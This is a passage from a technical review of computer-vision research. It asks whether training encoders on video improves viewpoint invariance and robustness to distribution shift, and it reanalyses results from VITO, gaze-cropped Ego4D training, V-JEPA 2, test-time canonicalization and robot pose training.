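On COIL-100, temporal pairs improved accuracy by 10 to 11 points for the ResNet-50 and by 6 to 9 points for the ViT, with or without cropping. Cropping alone added 5 points for the ResNet-50 and nothing for the ViT. Most of the improvement across viewpoints therefore came from the temporal pairs.

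On CORe50, temporal pairs worked better with gaze crops, which remove much of the background that neighbouring frames share, than with whole frames. With whole frames, they raised the ResNet-50's accuracy by 3 points and lowered the ViT's by 5. With gaze crops, they raised accuracy by 11 points for the ResNet-50 and 1.5 points for the ViT. The ViT's drop in accuracy on whole frames is what one would expect if it had learned to match frames by their backgrounds. Cropping without temporal pairs didn't help either network on this test.

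The CORe50 results are noisy, though. With gaze crops, the ResNet-50 scored 24.12% with a window of 2 seconds, 28.26% with 3, 24.12% again with 4 and 28.04% with 5. A real effect of window length probably wouldn't rise and fall like this, so differences of about four points may be chance. With a window of 2 or 4 seconds, the headline gain of 5.4 points over ordinary training would have been only 1.3. The effect of the crop is larger, at 7 to 8 points, and appears in both networks, but the comparison is worth repeating with several training runs. The COIL-100 results are much steadier, with the ResNet-50 scoring between 78% and 83% for every window from 1 to 5 seconds, compared with 69.67% without temporal pairs.

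Widening the window from 0 to 4 seconds raised the ViT's accuracy on COIL-100 from 78.83% to 88.90% but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 50.40% to 47.71%. Schaumlöffel and colleagues say it is unclear why the ViT became worse at recognizing categories. One possibility is that the extra pairs of different objects in longer windows teach the encoder to ignore some differences between categories.

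The same tables show that scene recognition suffered because of the cropping. With whole frames and no temporal pairs, the ViT named 44.49% of scenes correctly. Gaze crops alone reduced this to 36.53%, and adding pairs 3 seconds apart brought it back to about 42%. The pairs restored much of the lost scene information because crops taken close together in time can share a setting. Over three seconds, a person may look at the stove, the sink and the table, and those crops have the kitchen in common even if each one excludes the background.

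### Deleting the background or the object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues measured reliance on the background more directly using ImageNet-9, which includes versions of its photographs without the background and versions in which pieces of background replace the main object. They trained a linear probe on ordinary ImageNet photographs, then compared its accuracy on the altered photographs with its accuracy on the originals.

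Compared with encoders trained on wider views, those trained on crops of 224 or 336 pixels lost less accuracy when the background was missing and more when the object was missing. Both results suggest that they relied more on the object. Crops of 112 pixels had the opposite effect, presumably because they cut off too much of the object.

The result for missing backgrounds is more convincing than the one for missing objects, because an encoder that starts with higher accuracy can lose more points when the object is removed. Suppose one encoder scores 80% on normal pictures and another scores 75%, and both fall to 30% without the object. The first loses 50 points and the second 45, though they recognize the background equally well. Higher starting accuracy can't explain a smaller loss when the background is removed.

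Every encoder in this comparison used a 3-second temporal window, and only the crop size varied. The test therefore shows that smaller crops reduce reliance on the background, but not that slowness does.

### Where the camera wearer looks

Cropping frames around a person's gaze might help because people look at objects, or only because the crop moves around. The researchers compared gaze crops with crops from the centre of the frame. The ResNet-50's average accuracy at recognizing individual objects was 67.00% with gaze crops and 62.83% with centre crops, but the ViT gained only about one point. The benefit was even smaller on other tasks, and the paper describes it as weak.

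They also tried crops around visually striking points, chosen by an older program that uses no eye-movement data. These reached 65.92% for individual objects. By the paper's own figures, that closes about three quarters of the gap between centre and gaze crops, though the paper calls it a small fraction. On categories and fine distinctions, such as between models of car, these crops did worse than centre crops, so human gaze does seem to select something more useful there.

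Only 45 hours of Ego4D have recorded gaze, and a model predicted gaze for the rest. Encoders trained on recorded gaze scored just 0.5 to 1.8 points higher than encoders trained on matched samples with predicted gaze. Prediction errors are therefore unlikely to explain why gaze helps so little.

In 2025 experiments, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of emphasising the centre of a picture. One simulated cortical magnification by enlarging the centre, and the other, foveation, blurred the edges but left the object at its original size. For SimCLR-TT with a small network (ResNet-18), magnification raised accuracy on CORe50 by 2.6 points and blurring raised it by only 0.5. On the toddlers' video, magnification raised accuracy by 0.6 points and blurring lowered it by 1.1. Making the object larger seems to matter more than making the background less distinct.

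Magnification also improved a supervised network's result on CORe50 by 2.4 points, so the benefit isn't specific to learning from time. The evidence is fairly weak because Yu and colleagues trained each network three times, and the improvements were statistically significant for ResNet-18 but not consistently for the larger ResNet-50.

### Objects that occur together

An encoder that never sees the background can still learn about an object's usual surroundings from successive glances, as when a cook looks from a knife to an onion. To test for this, Schaumlöffel and colleagues counted how often 80 kinds of object appear together in photographs. They then used a method developed for words to convert the counts into a list of numbers for each kind of object, so that objects often found together had similar lists.

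They then showed the trained networks photographs of isolated objects and compared the two sets of similarities. Their measure, centred kernel alignment, is 1 when both sets arrange the objects in the same way and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For the ViT trained on gaze crops, temporal pairs raised the alignment from 0.406 to about 0.481. With whole frames, it rose from 0.453 to 0.487. The increases were smaller for the ResNet-50, about 0.005 with crops and 0.020 with whole frames.

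This pattern fits how the images were made. A whole frame can show the knife and the onion together, so an encoder can learn the association without temporal information. A crop often shows only one of them, so the encoder has to learn the association from successive glances. The ViT learned some of the associations in Ego4D, such as pizza with refrigerators, but missed others, such as cups with forks.

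The photographs in this test showed each object without its usual surroundings, so the association with other objects was part of the representation of the object itself. Deleting the background from a test image would not remove that association.

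## Does learning from video make recognition more robust to distribution shift?

An encoder can become more invariant to viewpoint without becoming more accurate in unfamiliar conditions, so researchers have to measure robustness separately. The main positive result comes from VITO, the contrastive method with attention pooling that Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues at DeepMind developed in *Self-Supervised Video Pretraining Yields Strong Image Representations* (2022). The revised version, *Self-supervised video pretraining yields robust and more human-aligned visual representations* (2023), adds tests of robustness.

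### VITO's videos and training

Earlier video-trained encoders had done worse on image tasks than encoders trained on ImageNet photographs, and Parthasarathy and colleagues suspected that this was partly because of the videos themselves. They trained a still-image method, MoCLR, on single images from different collections and compared the resulting encoders on segmentation, the task of outlining the objects in a picture. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover. Replacing ImageNet with frames from Kinetics, a standard collection of action videos, lowered the score by 6.8 points. Since MoCLR used no information about time, the frames themselves must have been less useful for training than the ImageNet photographs.

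They therefore built a new collection, VideoNet:

1. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, they retrieved 5,000 video clips with the category's name or a synonym in the title.
2. They ran an ImageNet classifier on the first 100 frames of each clip, and discarded the clip if the classifier's first choice never matched the category.
3. They also discarded clips shorter than ten seconds.

Only 24% of the clips passed, which left 1,180,042.

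During training, VITO draws three frames at random from a stretch of 2.56 seconds, alters each one and trains their representations to be similar. Random draws produce more short gaps than long ones, and the median gap between two frames is 0.76 seconds. In that time, a mug that someone turns once every four seconds rotates by about 68 degrees, while the view of a parked car changes by only about 9 degrees for someone who takes 30 seconds to walk around it.

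VITO also raises the minimum size of the random crops from 8% of the picture, which is standard for training on photographs, to 40%. Two crops as small as 8% of a wide video frame can easily show different objects.

### Accuracy on neighbouring frames

To test robustness, Parthasarathy and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on ImageNet photographs. One test, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, measures accuracy on a central video frame and on the nearby frame where the model does worst. The table compares VITO with a supervised network, with DINO (a self-supervised method trained on photographs) and with two earlier video methods, VIVI and CycleContrast. All figures are percentages except the drop, which is in percentage points.

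| Encoder | Training images | ImageNet photographs | Central video frame | Worst nearby frame | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITO | VideoNet | 66.2 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 13.4 |
| Supervised | ImageNet | 76.1 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 15.3 |
| DINO | ImageNet | 75.3 | 65.2 | 52.0 | 13.2 |
| VIVI | YouTube-8M | 62.6 | 57.9 | 36.5 | 21.4 |
| CycleContrast | R2V2 | 55.6 | 50.4 | 30.1 | 20.3 |

VITO had the highest accuracy on both kinds of video frame, and on the worst frames it beat DINO by 5.2 points. But its accuracy dropped about as much as that of DINO, which had learned only from photographs. On the worst frames, VITO kept 81% of its accuracy, DINO 80% and the supervised network 77%. So VITO did better on these frames mainly because it did better on video frames in general, not because its answers were much more stable from one frame to the next.

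VITO's lead on video frames is surprising, since it was about ten points less accurate than the supervised network on ImageNet photographs. One possible reason is that VITO's encoder, unlike the supervised and DINO encoders, had trained on video frames, which are often blurred, compressed or badly framed. The test would then be a smaller distribution shift for VITO than for the other two, and an encoder trained on the same frames one at a time would have the same advantage.

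VIVI and CycleContrast were also trained on video but did much worse than VITO, so familiarity with video can't be the whole explanation. VIVI was only 3.6 points behind VITO on photographs but 20.7 points behind on the worst video frames. Training on video therefore doesn't reliably make an encoder robust, and something more specific about VITO's data or method must matter.

### Difficult photographs and corrupted images

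ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs chosen because a standard ImageNet classifier got them wrong. VITO classified 5.4% of them correctly and DINO 5.0%. Both models failed on almost all the images, so this test gives no real support for learning from video.

The results are better on ImageNet-3DCC, which adds realistic corruptions to photographs using the estimated distance to each part of the scene, so that fog, for example, is thicker over distant objects. Parthasarathy and colleagues used seven types of corruption: fog, flash, near focus, far focus, two kinds of motion blur, and camera jitter. They report similar results for ordinary two-dimensional noise.

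At the highest severity, VITO's accuracy fell by about 10 points less than the supervised network's. That is a large difference in the robustness gap, but VITO also started 9.9 points lower. If d is VITO's drop, the final accuracies are roughly

VITO: 66.2 − d

supervised: 76.1 − (d + 10) = 66.1 − d

The two networks are therefore about equally accurate on badly corrupted images, and the supervised network is clearly better on clean ones. Someone choosing a network for a camera that is sometimes used in fog would have little reason to prefer VITO.

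Some of the difference in the gap also comes from VITO's lower starting accuracy. If a corruption made each network lose half of its correct answers, the supervised network would drop 38 points and VITO 33. But this would explain the full 10-point difference only if the corruption eliminated nearly every correct answer, so VITO probably has higher effective robustness than the supervised network.

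It's less clear that VITO's robustness comes from the temporal structure of video. Its training always blurs at least one frame and often changes the frames' brightness and contrast. Four of the seven test corruptions are kinds of blur, and flash and fog change brightness and contrast. Standard supervised training usually alters images only by cropping and flipping them. A fairer comparison would be a network trained on photographs with the same alterations as VITO.

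None of these tests measures adversarial robustness.

### What else was different about VITO?

VITO learns without labels only in a limited sense. People labelled the photographs used to train the classifier that filtered videos for VideoNet, so human labels helped to choose the videos. The probes and the robustness tests also use ImageNet categories. The encoder isn't given a label for each video, but the filtering ensures that the videos mostly show things in the categories being tested.

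The filter could also reduce robustness to unusual viewpoints, because it favours videos that contain familiar views. A clip passes only if a classifier trained on photographs recognizes the object in at least one of the first 100 frames. A clip of a bus lying on its side throughout would probably fail, because such classifiers tend to mislabel overturned buses.

The segmentation results give some idea of how much the videos and the method each contributed. These encoders all trained for the same length of time.

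| Method | Videos | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| VITO | YouTube-8M | 71.8 |
| VITO | AudioSet | 73.6 |
| VITO | VideoNet | 75.5 |
| MoCLR, single frames | VideoNet | 72.8 |

Using VideoNet instead of YouTube-8M raised VITO's score by 3.7 points, and using VITO instead of MoCLR on VideoNet raised it by 2.7. So the choice of videos mattered at least as much as the method. But the filter doesn't explain all the differences in score. VIVI was also trained on YouTube-8M, for nearly as long, and scored 65.8, six points below VITO on the same collection.

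The 2.7 points also include the effects of changes unrelated to time. In separate experiments on segmentation, raising the minimum crop from 8% to 40% of the frame improved the score by 1.7 points, and representing the picture at two scales instead of one added 0.6. Lengthening the clip from 1.28 to 2.56 seconds added 1.0, but lengthening it to 3.2 seconds added nothing more. The gain from longer clips is good evidence that the timing of the frames matters for segmentation, but it is smaller than the gain from raising the minimum crop.

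The ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a method) in the paper's appendix measure segmentation and object detection, not robustness. In his doctoral dissertation, Parthasarathy makes the stronger claim that VITO needs dynamic temporal content for its improved robustness. The case for learning from time requires this to be true, but how much the claim supports that case depends on the comparison behind it. The cleanest comparison would keep the same videos, crops and attention pooling, but take all three views from one frame instead of three. Any robustness that remained would be due to the rest of the method.

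### Noise and video-trained action recognition

VITO's training rewards agreement between frames, but a network can learn from the order of a video in other ways. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis on Contextual Self-Supervised Video Representation Learning*, compared six methods under the same conditions. They trained two networks with each method, fine-tuned them with labels to recognize human actions, and then added four kinds of noise to the test videos. Their measure is the share of clean accuracy that the noise destroys:

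R = (clean accuracy − noisy accuracy) / clean accuracy

They call R a robustness score, although a higher value means a less robust network. The table gives it as a percentage.

| Training task | Contrastive? | R(2+1)D network | ShuffleNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the angle of a rotated clip (RotNet) | No | 10.7 | 28.3 |
| Put shuffled clips in order (VCOP) | No | 19.0 | 28.4 |
| Name the playback speed (PRP) | No | 70.1 | 22.8 |
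| Match altered clips from one video (CVRL) | Yes | 78.4 | 51.9 |
| Compare triplets of clips over time (TDL) | Yes | 26.7 | 43.5 |
| Compare playback speeds (RSPNet) | Yes | 68.8 | 28.6 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that contrastive methods are less robust to noise. With the R(2+1)D network, contrastive methods lost an average of 58% of their accuracy to noise, compared with 33% for the other methods. With ShuffleNet, the average losses were 41% and 27%. But each group has only three methods, and the robustness of some depends heavily on the network. PRP was the most robust method with ShuffleNet and the second least robust with R(2+1)D.

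Of the methods compared, CVRL most resembles VITO, because it trains a network to represent different clips from one video similarly. It lost the most accuracy with both networks, which suggests that agreement over time doesn't necessarily protect a model from noise. However, recognizing an action is a different task from recognizing an object, and fine-tuning may have changed much of what the networks had learned.

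A network can also have a low R but poor accuracy. With 50,000 training videos, the R(2+1)D network reached 78.0% on clean clips after RSPNet training and 30.2% after TDL training. If the noise test used the same networks, their accuracy would have fallen to about 24% for RSPNet and 22% for TDL, nearly equal despite very different values of R. VCOP would have been the most accurate of the six, at about 42%. It learns from temporal order but isn't trained to keep its representation constant, so order might help in ways other than by encouraging slowness.

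The choice of training videos mattered here too. When Kumar and colleagues trained CVRL on Something-Something-v2 instead of Kinetics, its accuracy on UCF101, another collection of action videos, fell by 40%. This fits the VITO results, where a better-matched video collection made a large difference.

### Using motion during recognition

VITO uses video only during training. Once trained, it recognizes one image at a time, so it can't use an object's movement to separate the object from the background. A model that takes in several frames at once can, at least in principle. These are different ways to make recognition more robust, and evidence that one works isn't evidence that the other does.

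In *Recur, Attend or Convolve?*, Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues (2021) tested whether the way a network combines frames affects its robustness. They made short videos in which a dot or a handwritten digit traces one of five paths, such as a circle or a spiral, and trained networks to name the path. They could replace the dot with a digit, or add a noisy background, without changing the answer. The digit is unrelated to the path, so a network can succeed only by following the movement.

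Broomé and colleagues also trained networks on videos of competitive dives and tested them on two kinds of altered video. One kind kept the divers and blurred the background, and the other covered the divers and kept the background. A network that recognizes dives by movement should do well when the divers are visible and no better than chance, about 2%, when they are covered. They conclude that recurrent networks, which process frames in order and carry information forward, may have an advantage under such shifts. They trained all their networks from scratch with labels, so the finding is about network design, not learning from unlabelled video. The networks were also much weaker than the best ones of the time.

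The more recent *Motion-Dependent Object Perception Reveals Limits of Current Video Neural Networks* reports that image and video networks were about equally good at judging the position and size of still objects. When the objects moved, people and several video networks became more accurate, but the image networks did not. Networks whose internal responses were more like those of monkeys' inferior temporal cortex also matched the human pattern more closely. Motion can therefore help an artificial system find an object if the system combines information across frames.

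This ability may depend on the object looking normal. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (2026) trained decoders, simple classifiers much like linear probes, to read the direction of motion from the responses of networks and monkeys to natural videos. It then tested the decoders on videos that kept the motion but removed the objects' appearance. The decoders still worked on the monkeys' responses but failed on those of the video networks, which seem to have encoded motion in a way that was tied to how the moving objects looked.

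A less extreme test had a more encouraging result. In *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways*, Maver, Friedman and colleagues used 2,520 short videos of abstract 3D shapes turning through 50 degrees, with textures covering both the shape and the background. Video networks trained by prediction best matched the responses of people and monkeys, and the networks that matched most closely were also best at recognizing a shape when its texture changed. The texture was unfamiliar but still visible, so the networks had something to track, and they might fail if it disappeared.

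### Does V-JEPA 2 keep track of what it can't see?

V-JEPA 2's predictive training doesn't directly reward invariance, and the model retains a lot of information about appearance. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested a large version of the model on pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as a solid object stopping at an obstacle or passing through it. The pairs came in four visual appearances. Linear probes trained on the model identified the appearance about 98% of the time (chance is 25%), but told possible events from impossible ones only about 58% of the time (chance is 50%).

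These percentages show that V-JEPA 2 hasn't become invariant to appearance. They come from different tasks, so they don't show that it encodes more information about appearance than about physics. Encoding appearance needn't make it fragile, since a classifier can ignore appearance. But if a classifier is trained under a single set of conditions in which appearance happens to predict the label, nothing in training discourages it from using appearance. V-JEPA 2 beat both VideoMAE 2 and simple pixel statistics at detecting impossible events, but the models differ in design and training data, so this advantage may not come from predicting representations.

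A robust system must also handle occlusion. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested whether V-JEPA 2's predictor represents an object as still present after it goes out of sight. The researchers hid one region of a scene, then checked whether the prediction for that region was closer to the representation of a scene with the object or without it.

For a moving object, all three sizes of the model predicted its presence for a single time step, the shortest unit of video the model processes, and then its absence. They did somewhat better with stationary objects. From about half a second after the object disappeared, the smallest model, ViT-L, predicted its presence in 16% of scenes on average, ViT-H in 41%, and the largest, ViT-g, in 13%, so making the model bigger didn't solve the problem. Copying the last visible representation would have given the right answer in 97–98% of scenes.

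This is probably because V-JEPA 2's training hides the same regions throughout a clip, so its predictor gets little practice with things that are visible at first and hidden later. When the researchers retrained the predictor on natural video and hid regions for only part of the clip, it retained moving objects for 1.1 seconds and stationary ones until the end of the test. Even then, it had learned that a hidden object stays where it was. It had not learned that the object keeps moving, which a driver needs to expect when a child runs behind a parked van.

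This tests the predictor, whereas many applications use only the encoder. It also isn't a standard test of distribution shift, because the researchers didn't compare recognition accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions. But it is a good example of how the details of a training task can matter more than the use of video. V-JEPA 2's training videos presumably show many objects passing behind others, yet the model didn't learn that hidden objects continue to exist.

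### How well do the three claims hold up?

The argument that learning from video improves robustness depends on three assumptions: the video contains the relevant changes, training makes the representation invariant to them, and this invariance carries over to unfamiliar conditions.

Video contains many ordinary changes of viewpoint. VITO's frames are usually less than a second apart, but training can also link views that never appear in the same pair. If the encoder learns to match the front of a mug to its side, and the side to its back, it will tend to give the front and back similar representations. This works only if videos contain the views in between. Most videos of buses don't show one overturning, and a filter that favours recognizable objects makes such footage even rarer. Fog also doesn't usually appear within 2.56 seconds. The claim therefore holds for common changes, but not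 for many of the rare ones that matter most for safety.

There is reasonable evidence that contrastive training on video produces invariance to the changes the video contains. Besides the higher viewpoint scores that Purushwalkam and Gupta measured, VITO did well on DAVIS, a test in which a program is given an object's outline in one frame and has to follow the object through a video by matching features. VITO scored 65.5 for region accuracy, compared with 63.1 to 63.8 for five encoders trained on photographs. VFS, another video method, scored almost as well, at 65.3. But on segmenting still photographs, VFS scored only 63.9 to VITO's 76.3, so features that stay stable over time aren't necessarily good for other tasks. The claim also doesn't cover models such as V-JEPA 2, which keep information about appearance, so if they turn out to be robust, invariance may not be the reason.

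The evidence that invariance carries over is weakest. If temporal invariance caused VITO's robustness, the clearest benefit should be on neighbouring video frames, which change in the ways it trained on. Yet its accuracy dropped there by as much as DINO's. Its biggest advantage over the supervised network was on corrupted photographs, and several of those corruptions resemble alterations added by hand during its training. Motion blur does vary between neighbouring frames, so separate results for each corruption would help show whether temporal invariance contributed. VITO is evidence that an encoder trained on well-chosen video can be more robust in some conditions than one trained on photographs, but its data and image alterations explain the results about as well as temporal invariance does.

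## Can the same robustness be had without temporal learning?

VITO's training videos and image alterations may account for much of its robustness. If so, an encoder trained on sufficiently varied still images might be just as robust. Engineers can also correct an unusual picture before the encoder processes it, or train a robot's vision directly on where things are in space.

### Training on frames or on clips

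Researchers can test what temporal learning adds by training one encoder on clips and another on single frames from the same videos. Kuhn and colleagues compared LeVJEPA, which matches altered views of a whole clip, with DINOv2, a leading self-supervised method for still images. They gave both the same total computation, then froze the encoders and trained a small classifier on each. DINOv2 was better at naming objects in ImageNet photographs (53.8% against 50.7%), while LeVJEPA was much better at classifying movements in Something-Something-v2 (30.4% against 16.9%).

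The classifier may account for part of the gap on movements. An image encoder processes each frame separately, so the classifier has to detect what moved. Englert and Dubbelman (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, added trainable layers that combine information across frames. With these layers, their DINOv2 encoder reached 49.5% on the same movement test, close to VideoMAE's 51.3%. They also trained DINOv2 for longer (80,000 updates instead of 11,400), so the extra layers may not explain the whole difference.

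Englert and Dubbelman trained seven methods on the same action videos, with the same encoder design and number of updates. The amount of computation still differed, because some methods process more images per update. The table shows part of their results. The first three score columns give the percentage of correct answers, and the tracking column gives an overlap score out of 100.

| Method | Training input | ImageNet | Movements | Camera rotation | Point tracking |
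|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Frames | 62.2 | 49.5 | 45.2 | 66.0 |
| Masked reconstruction | Frames | 42.7 | 47.8 | 86.2 | 70.3 |
| VideoMAE | Clips | 23.6 | 51.3 | 90.7 | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 with VideoMAE | Both | 62.7 | 52.8 | 81.6 | 65.7 |

DINOv2 beat the other six methods on every test with still images. VideoMAE was twice as accurate as DINOv2 at judging how the camera had rotated, but the same kind of reconstruction applied to single frames was nearly twice as accurate too. Most of the advantage therefore comes from reconstructing pixels, not from learning across time. VideoMAE's score also relied on a pretrained module that combines frames. Without the module, it fell to 84.4%, slightly below single-frame reconstruction. Temporal learning seemed to matter more for methods that predict representations, which scored 39.0% on camera rotation when trained on frames and 83.8% when trained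 on clips, though again with the help of the module.

Adding VideoMAE to DINOv2 slightly improved classification and segmentation. Adding single-frame reconstruction instead had a similar effect, with 62.8% on ImageNet, so even this gain doesn't require video. Compared with DINOv2 alone, adding VideoMAE barely changed tracking and raised accuracy on camera rotation by 36 points. Englert and Dubbelman describe the combination as worse at tracking and at judging camera movement, which is true only in comparison with VideoMAE alone.

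Neither study tested its encoders under a distribution shift, so any conclusion about robustness is an inference. In the comparison by Kuhn and colleagues, LeVJEPA scored 3.1 points below DINOv2 on ImageNet. It would name objects more accurately than DINOv2 under a shift only if its accuracy fell by over 3.1 points less. DINOv2's low score on camera rotation suggests that an encoder can discard much of the information about viewpoint without training on pairs of video frames. But that information might still be present in a form that the small classifier couldn't use.

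Both comparisons were also small in scale. Each of Englert and Dubbelman's runs took 144 to 224 GPU-hours, whereas the original DINOv2 took about 22,000 and learned from 142 million images. The ranking could change at DINOv2's scale.

### How much variety do photographs need?

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos argued in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) that invariance comes from variation in the data. On this view, video is useful because it contains variation, and a large enough collection of photographs might teach the same invariance.

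All three also worked on a larger test, *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022). The team placed 3D models of 2,700 objects on photographic backgrounds and rendered more than 7 million images. They trained each of 11 pretrained encoders to classify objects shown in one standard setting, such as upright and at a fixed size, then tested it on new objects from the same categories, changing one factor at a time. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for a linear probe and for fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole network.

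| What changed | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 42.0 | 50.0 |
| Background | 26.2 | 22.1 |
| Size | 22.7 | 20.2 |
| Position | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Colour of the light | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Fine-tuning slightly raised accuracy on unusual poses, from about 30% to about 33%, although Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that it harms robustness. The gap for pose grew because accuracy in the standard setting rose more, from 72.3% to 82.7%.

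They suggest that the networks coped with changes of position and colour because ordinary image alterations can imitate these changes but not the rotation of an object. This supports the case for learning from video, at least for pose and size, which vary widely when people handle objects.

Pretraining on more photographs helped only slightly. Four types of network came in two versions, one pretrained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and the other on 14 million. After fine-tuning, the larger collection reduced the average gap for pose from 50.4 to 47.7 points and for background from 21.0 to 16.8. But for one network, a ResNet-50, the background gap grew from 18.4 to 29.9 points. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, still lost 50.8 points on unusual poses.

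The researchers then added variation to the labelled training images. When every object appeared in varied conditions, the gaps shrank, although for pose and size this required at least half of the images to be varied. Varying only a few objects widened the gaps. When 5% of the objects varied in position or lighting, the gaps for those changes rose to nearly 40 points, from about 5 for position and 2 for lighting with no variation.

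The benefit of variation also transferred badly between categories. When only half of the categories varied in training, the average gap for the others was 50 points, and only those very similar to the varied categories benefited. One plausible explanation is that the network learned to treat an odd pose as evidence for one of the varied categories. For example, if only mugs and chairs appeared sideways in training, the network might classify a sideways bus as one of them.

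This matters for video too, because mugs are upside down far more often than buses are. But Ibrahim and colleagues added the variation while training with labels, which can reward a model for linking an odd pose to a category. Self-supervised training on video uses no category labels, so what it learns might transfer better.

These encoders date from 2022 or earlier. Gemini 1.5 Flash later achieved a near-perfect score on rotated objects, which suggests that a large general model can do much better. But it differs from these encoders in too many ways to attribute the improvement to variety alone.

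### Views that confuse large image models

Instead of choosing difficult poses in advance, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, searched for views at which a small camera movement causes a large change in the representation. For a view v, they computed

instability(v) = average distance between h(v) and h(u), over nearby views u

where distance means one minus the cosine similarity. They labelled the highest 3% of scores unstable and did this separately for nine encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP.

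Some unstable views are accidental, meaning the camera happens to line up with the object in a way that hides its shape. A painting seen exactly from the side, for example, looks like a thin line. Others show plenty of the object but from an uncommon direction. One model misclassified a mattress as a computer in a view of this kind.

A linear probe on DINOv2 correctly identified 95.3% of household products from stable views, 76.4% from uncommon ones and 72.2% from accidental ones. For SigLIP, the figures were 96.0%, 81.8% and 73.8%. On videos of real objects, SigLIP's accuracy on uncommon views was 99.1%, but DINOv2's fell from 98.9% to 84.0%. These figures don't rank the encoders fairly, because each encoder had a different set of unstable views. The sets of accidental views overlapped moderately, but the sets of uncommon views overlapped very little (0.12, where 1 is complete overlap),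 so a viewpoint that is reliable for one encoder may cause errors in another.

Part of the failure can come from the classifier. When CLIP matched product pictures to category names without further training, it classified only 0.84% of accidental views correctly. A linear probe on the same encoder classified 63.2% correctly. But the probe may have guessed the category without recognizing the object, if most things that look like a thin line from the side are wall art.

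*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* found that viewpoint still affects newer encoders such as DINOv3. No amount of training on photographs or video can recover what an accidental view hides, but moving the camera can reveal it, which is a reason to use several frames during recognition.

### Finding a familiar version of the picture

Test-time canonicalization leaves the trained model as it is and changes the picture. Singhal, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception*, do this with a method called FoCAL. It generates many versions of the input, gives each an "energy" that is low for typical pictures, and passes the version with the lowest energy to the classifier f:

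t* = the transformation t with the lowest E(t(x))

answer = f(t*(x))

Suppose the transformations are eight rotations, 45 degrees apart. An upright photograph of a mug and a copy tilted by one of these angles produce the same eight pictures, apart from some lost corners. The same picture therefore has the lowest energy in both cases, and the classifier gives it the same label. This works for any energy function, even one that is lowest for upside-down mugs. The choice of energy function still matters because the classifier must also label the chosen picture correctly.

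FoCAL's energy has two parts. One uses CLIP to compare the picture with a list of category names:

E_CLIP = α · (average match) − β · (best match)

so a picture that clearly matches one name gets a low energy. The other part adds noise to the picture and measures how well Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can predict that noise. It usually does so better for typical pictures.

With CLIP as the classifier, the method raised accuracy on randomly rotated ImageNet photographs from 67.0% to 73.9%, but lowered it on upright ones from 77.1% to 75.2%. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if more than about 22% of the photographs are randomly rotated. For a ResNet-50, which lost 8.9 points on upright photographs and gained 13.4 on rotated ones, the threshold is 40%. Skipping the method on upright photographs would reduce the loss, and in a preliminary experiment Singhal and colleagues could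 detect upright photographs with 95% accuracy.

A change of viewpoint is harder because the program has to generate the parts of the object that the picture doesn't show. FoCAL uses a generator called TRELLIS to build a 3D model from a single picture, then renders it from up to 60 directions and chooses a typical view. On each object's worst view, this raised accuracy from 12% to 62%. A single random render of the same 3D model gave 56.2%, so most of that gain didn't depend on choosing a typical view. The choice mattered more when accuracy was averaged over all views, with FoCAL scoring 79.5% and a random render 67.8%.

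The results on real video frames need the same caution. Singhal and colleagues selected frames on which the classifier gave the correct label a probability below 30%, so almost any change to the picture was likely to help. FoCAL raised accuracy from 5.7% to 49.5%, but rotating the flat picture at random raised it to 38.8%, and always using the same view of the 3D model raised it to 45.9%.

The method took 13.3 seconds per picture in the viewpoint experiments, with code that hadn't been optimized for speed, and about half a second for rotation. Someone also has to decide which transformations to search, so the method can't correct a change that nobody anticipated.

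The most typical version of an image can also misrepresent the scene. Given day and night versions of a street, choosing by energy selected the day version 91% of the time. That may help a classifier name a parked car, but a driving system still has to account for the darkness. It could record which transformation was chosen, much as an equivariant representation keeps the viewpoint, but it would have no such record of which parts of a generated 3D model were wrong.

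### Training robots on geometry

A robot that learns from demonstrations filmed by one fixed camera often fails when someone moves the camera. Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIEWPACT*, address this by also training the robot's network on simulated scenes rendered from many directions. For each rendered picture, the network has to predict the position and orientation of the object and of the robot's gripper, both measured relative to the camera:

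loss = action loss + λ · pose loss

Unlike a slowness objective, the pose loss requires an object's position and angle to be recoverable from the representation, so its goal is closer to equivariance than to invariance.

In five simulated tasks with new camera positions, average success rose from 37.4% to 78.4%. Success was 55.2% with only the object's pose as a target and 45.2% with only the gripper's pose. The choice of targets therefore matters as well as the extra pictures, although a network trained on those pictures without pose targets would be a useful comparison. On four tasks with a real robot, success was 68.1%, against 3.1% for ordinary training from the fixed camera and 30.6% for the best alternative.

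Learning where things are from any angle helped the robot mainly with changes in camera position. Tu and colleagues found only modest average gains with new objects, new scenes or a different type of camera, and some tasks didn't improve at all.

Sathua, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2026), in *ARGUS*, apply canonicalization to robots, with two cameras in place of a search. Their method works as follows:

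1. A pretrained 3D vision model, VGGT, turns the two cameras' pictures into a cloud of coloured points.
2. The program corrects the size of the cloud using the known distance between the cameras. If they are 60 cm apart and the cloud puts them 1.2 units apart, each unit is 50 cm.
3. It lines the cloud up with the robot and renders it from one standard viewpoint.
4. The robot's control network receives only this rendered picture, both in training and in use.

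The cameras could be almost anywhere around the table. In tests on real robots, the method outperformed three others across new camera positions. On a towel-unfolding task, it reached 90% success with a quarter of the training that an unmodified control network needed.

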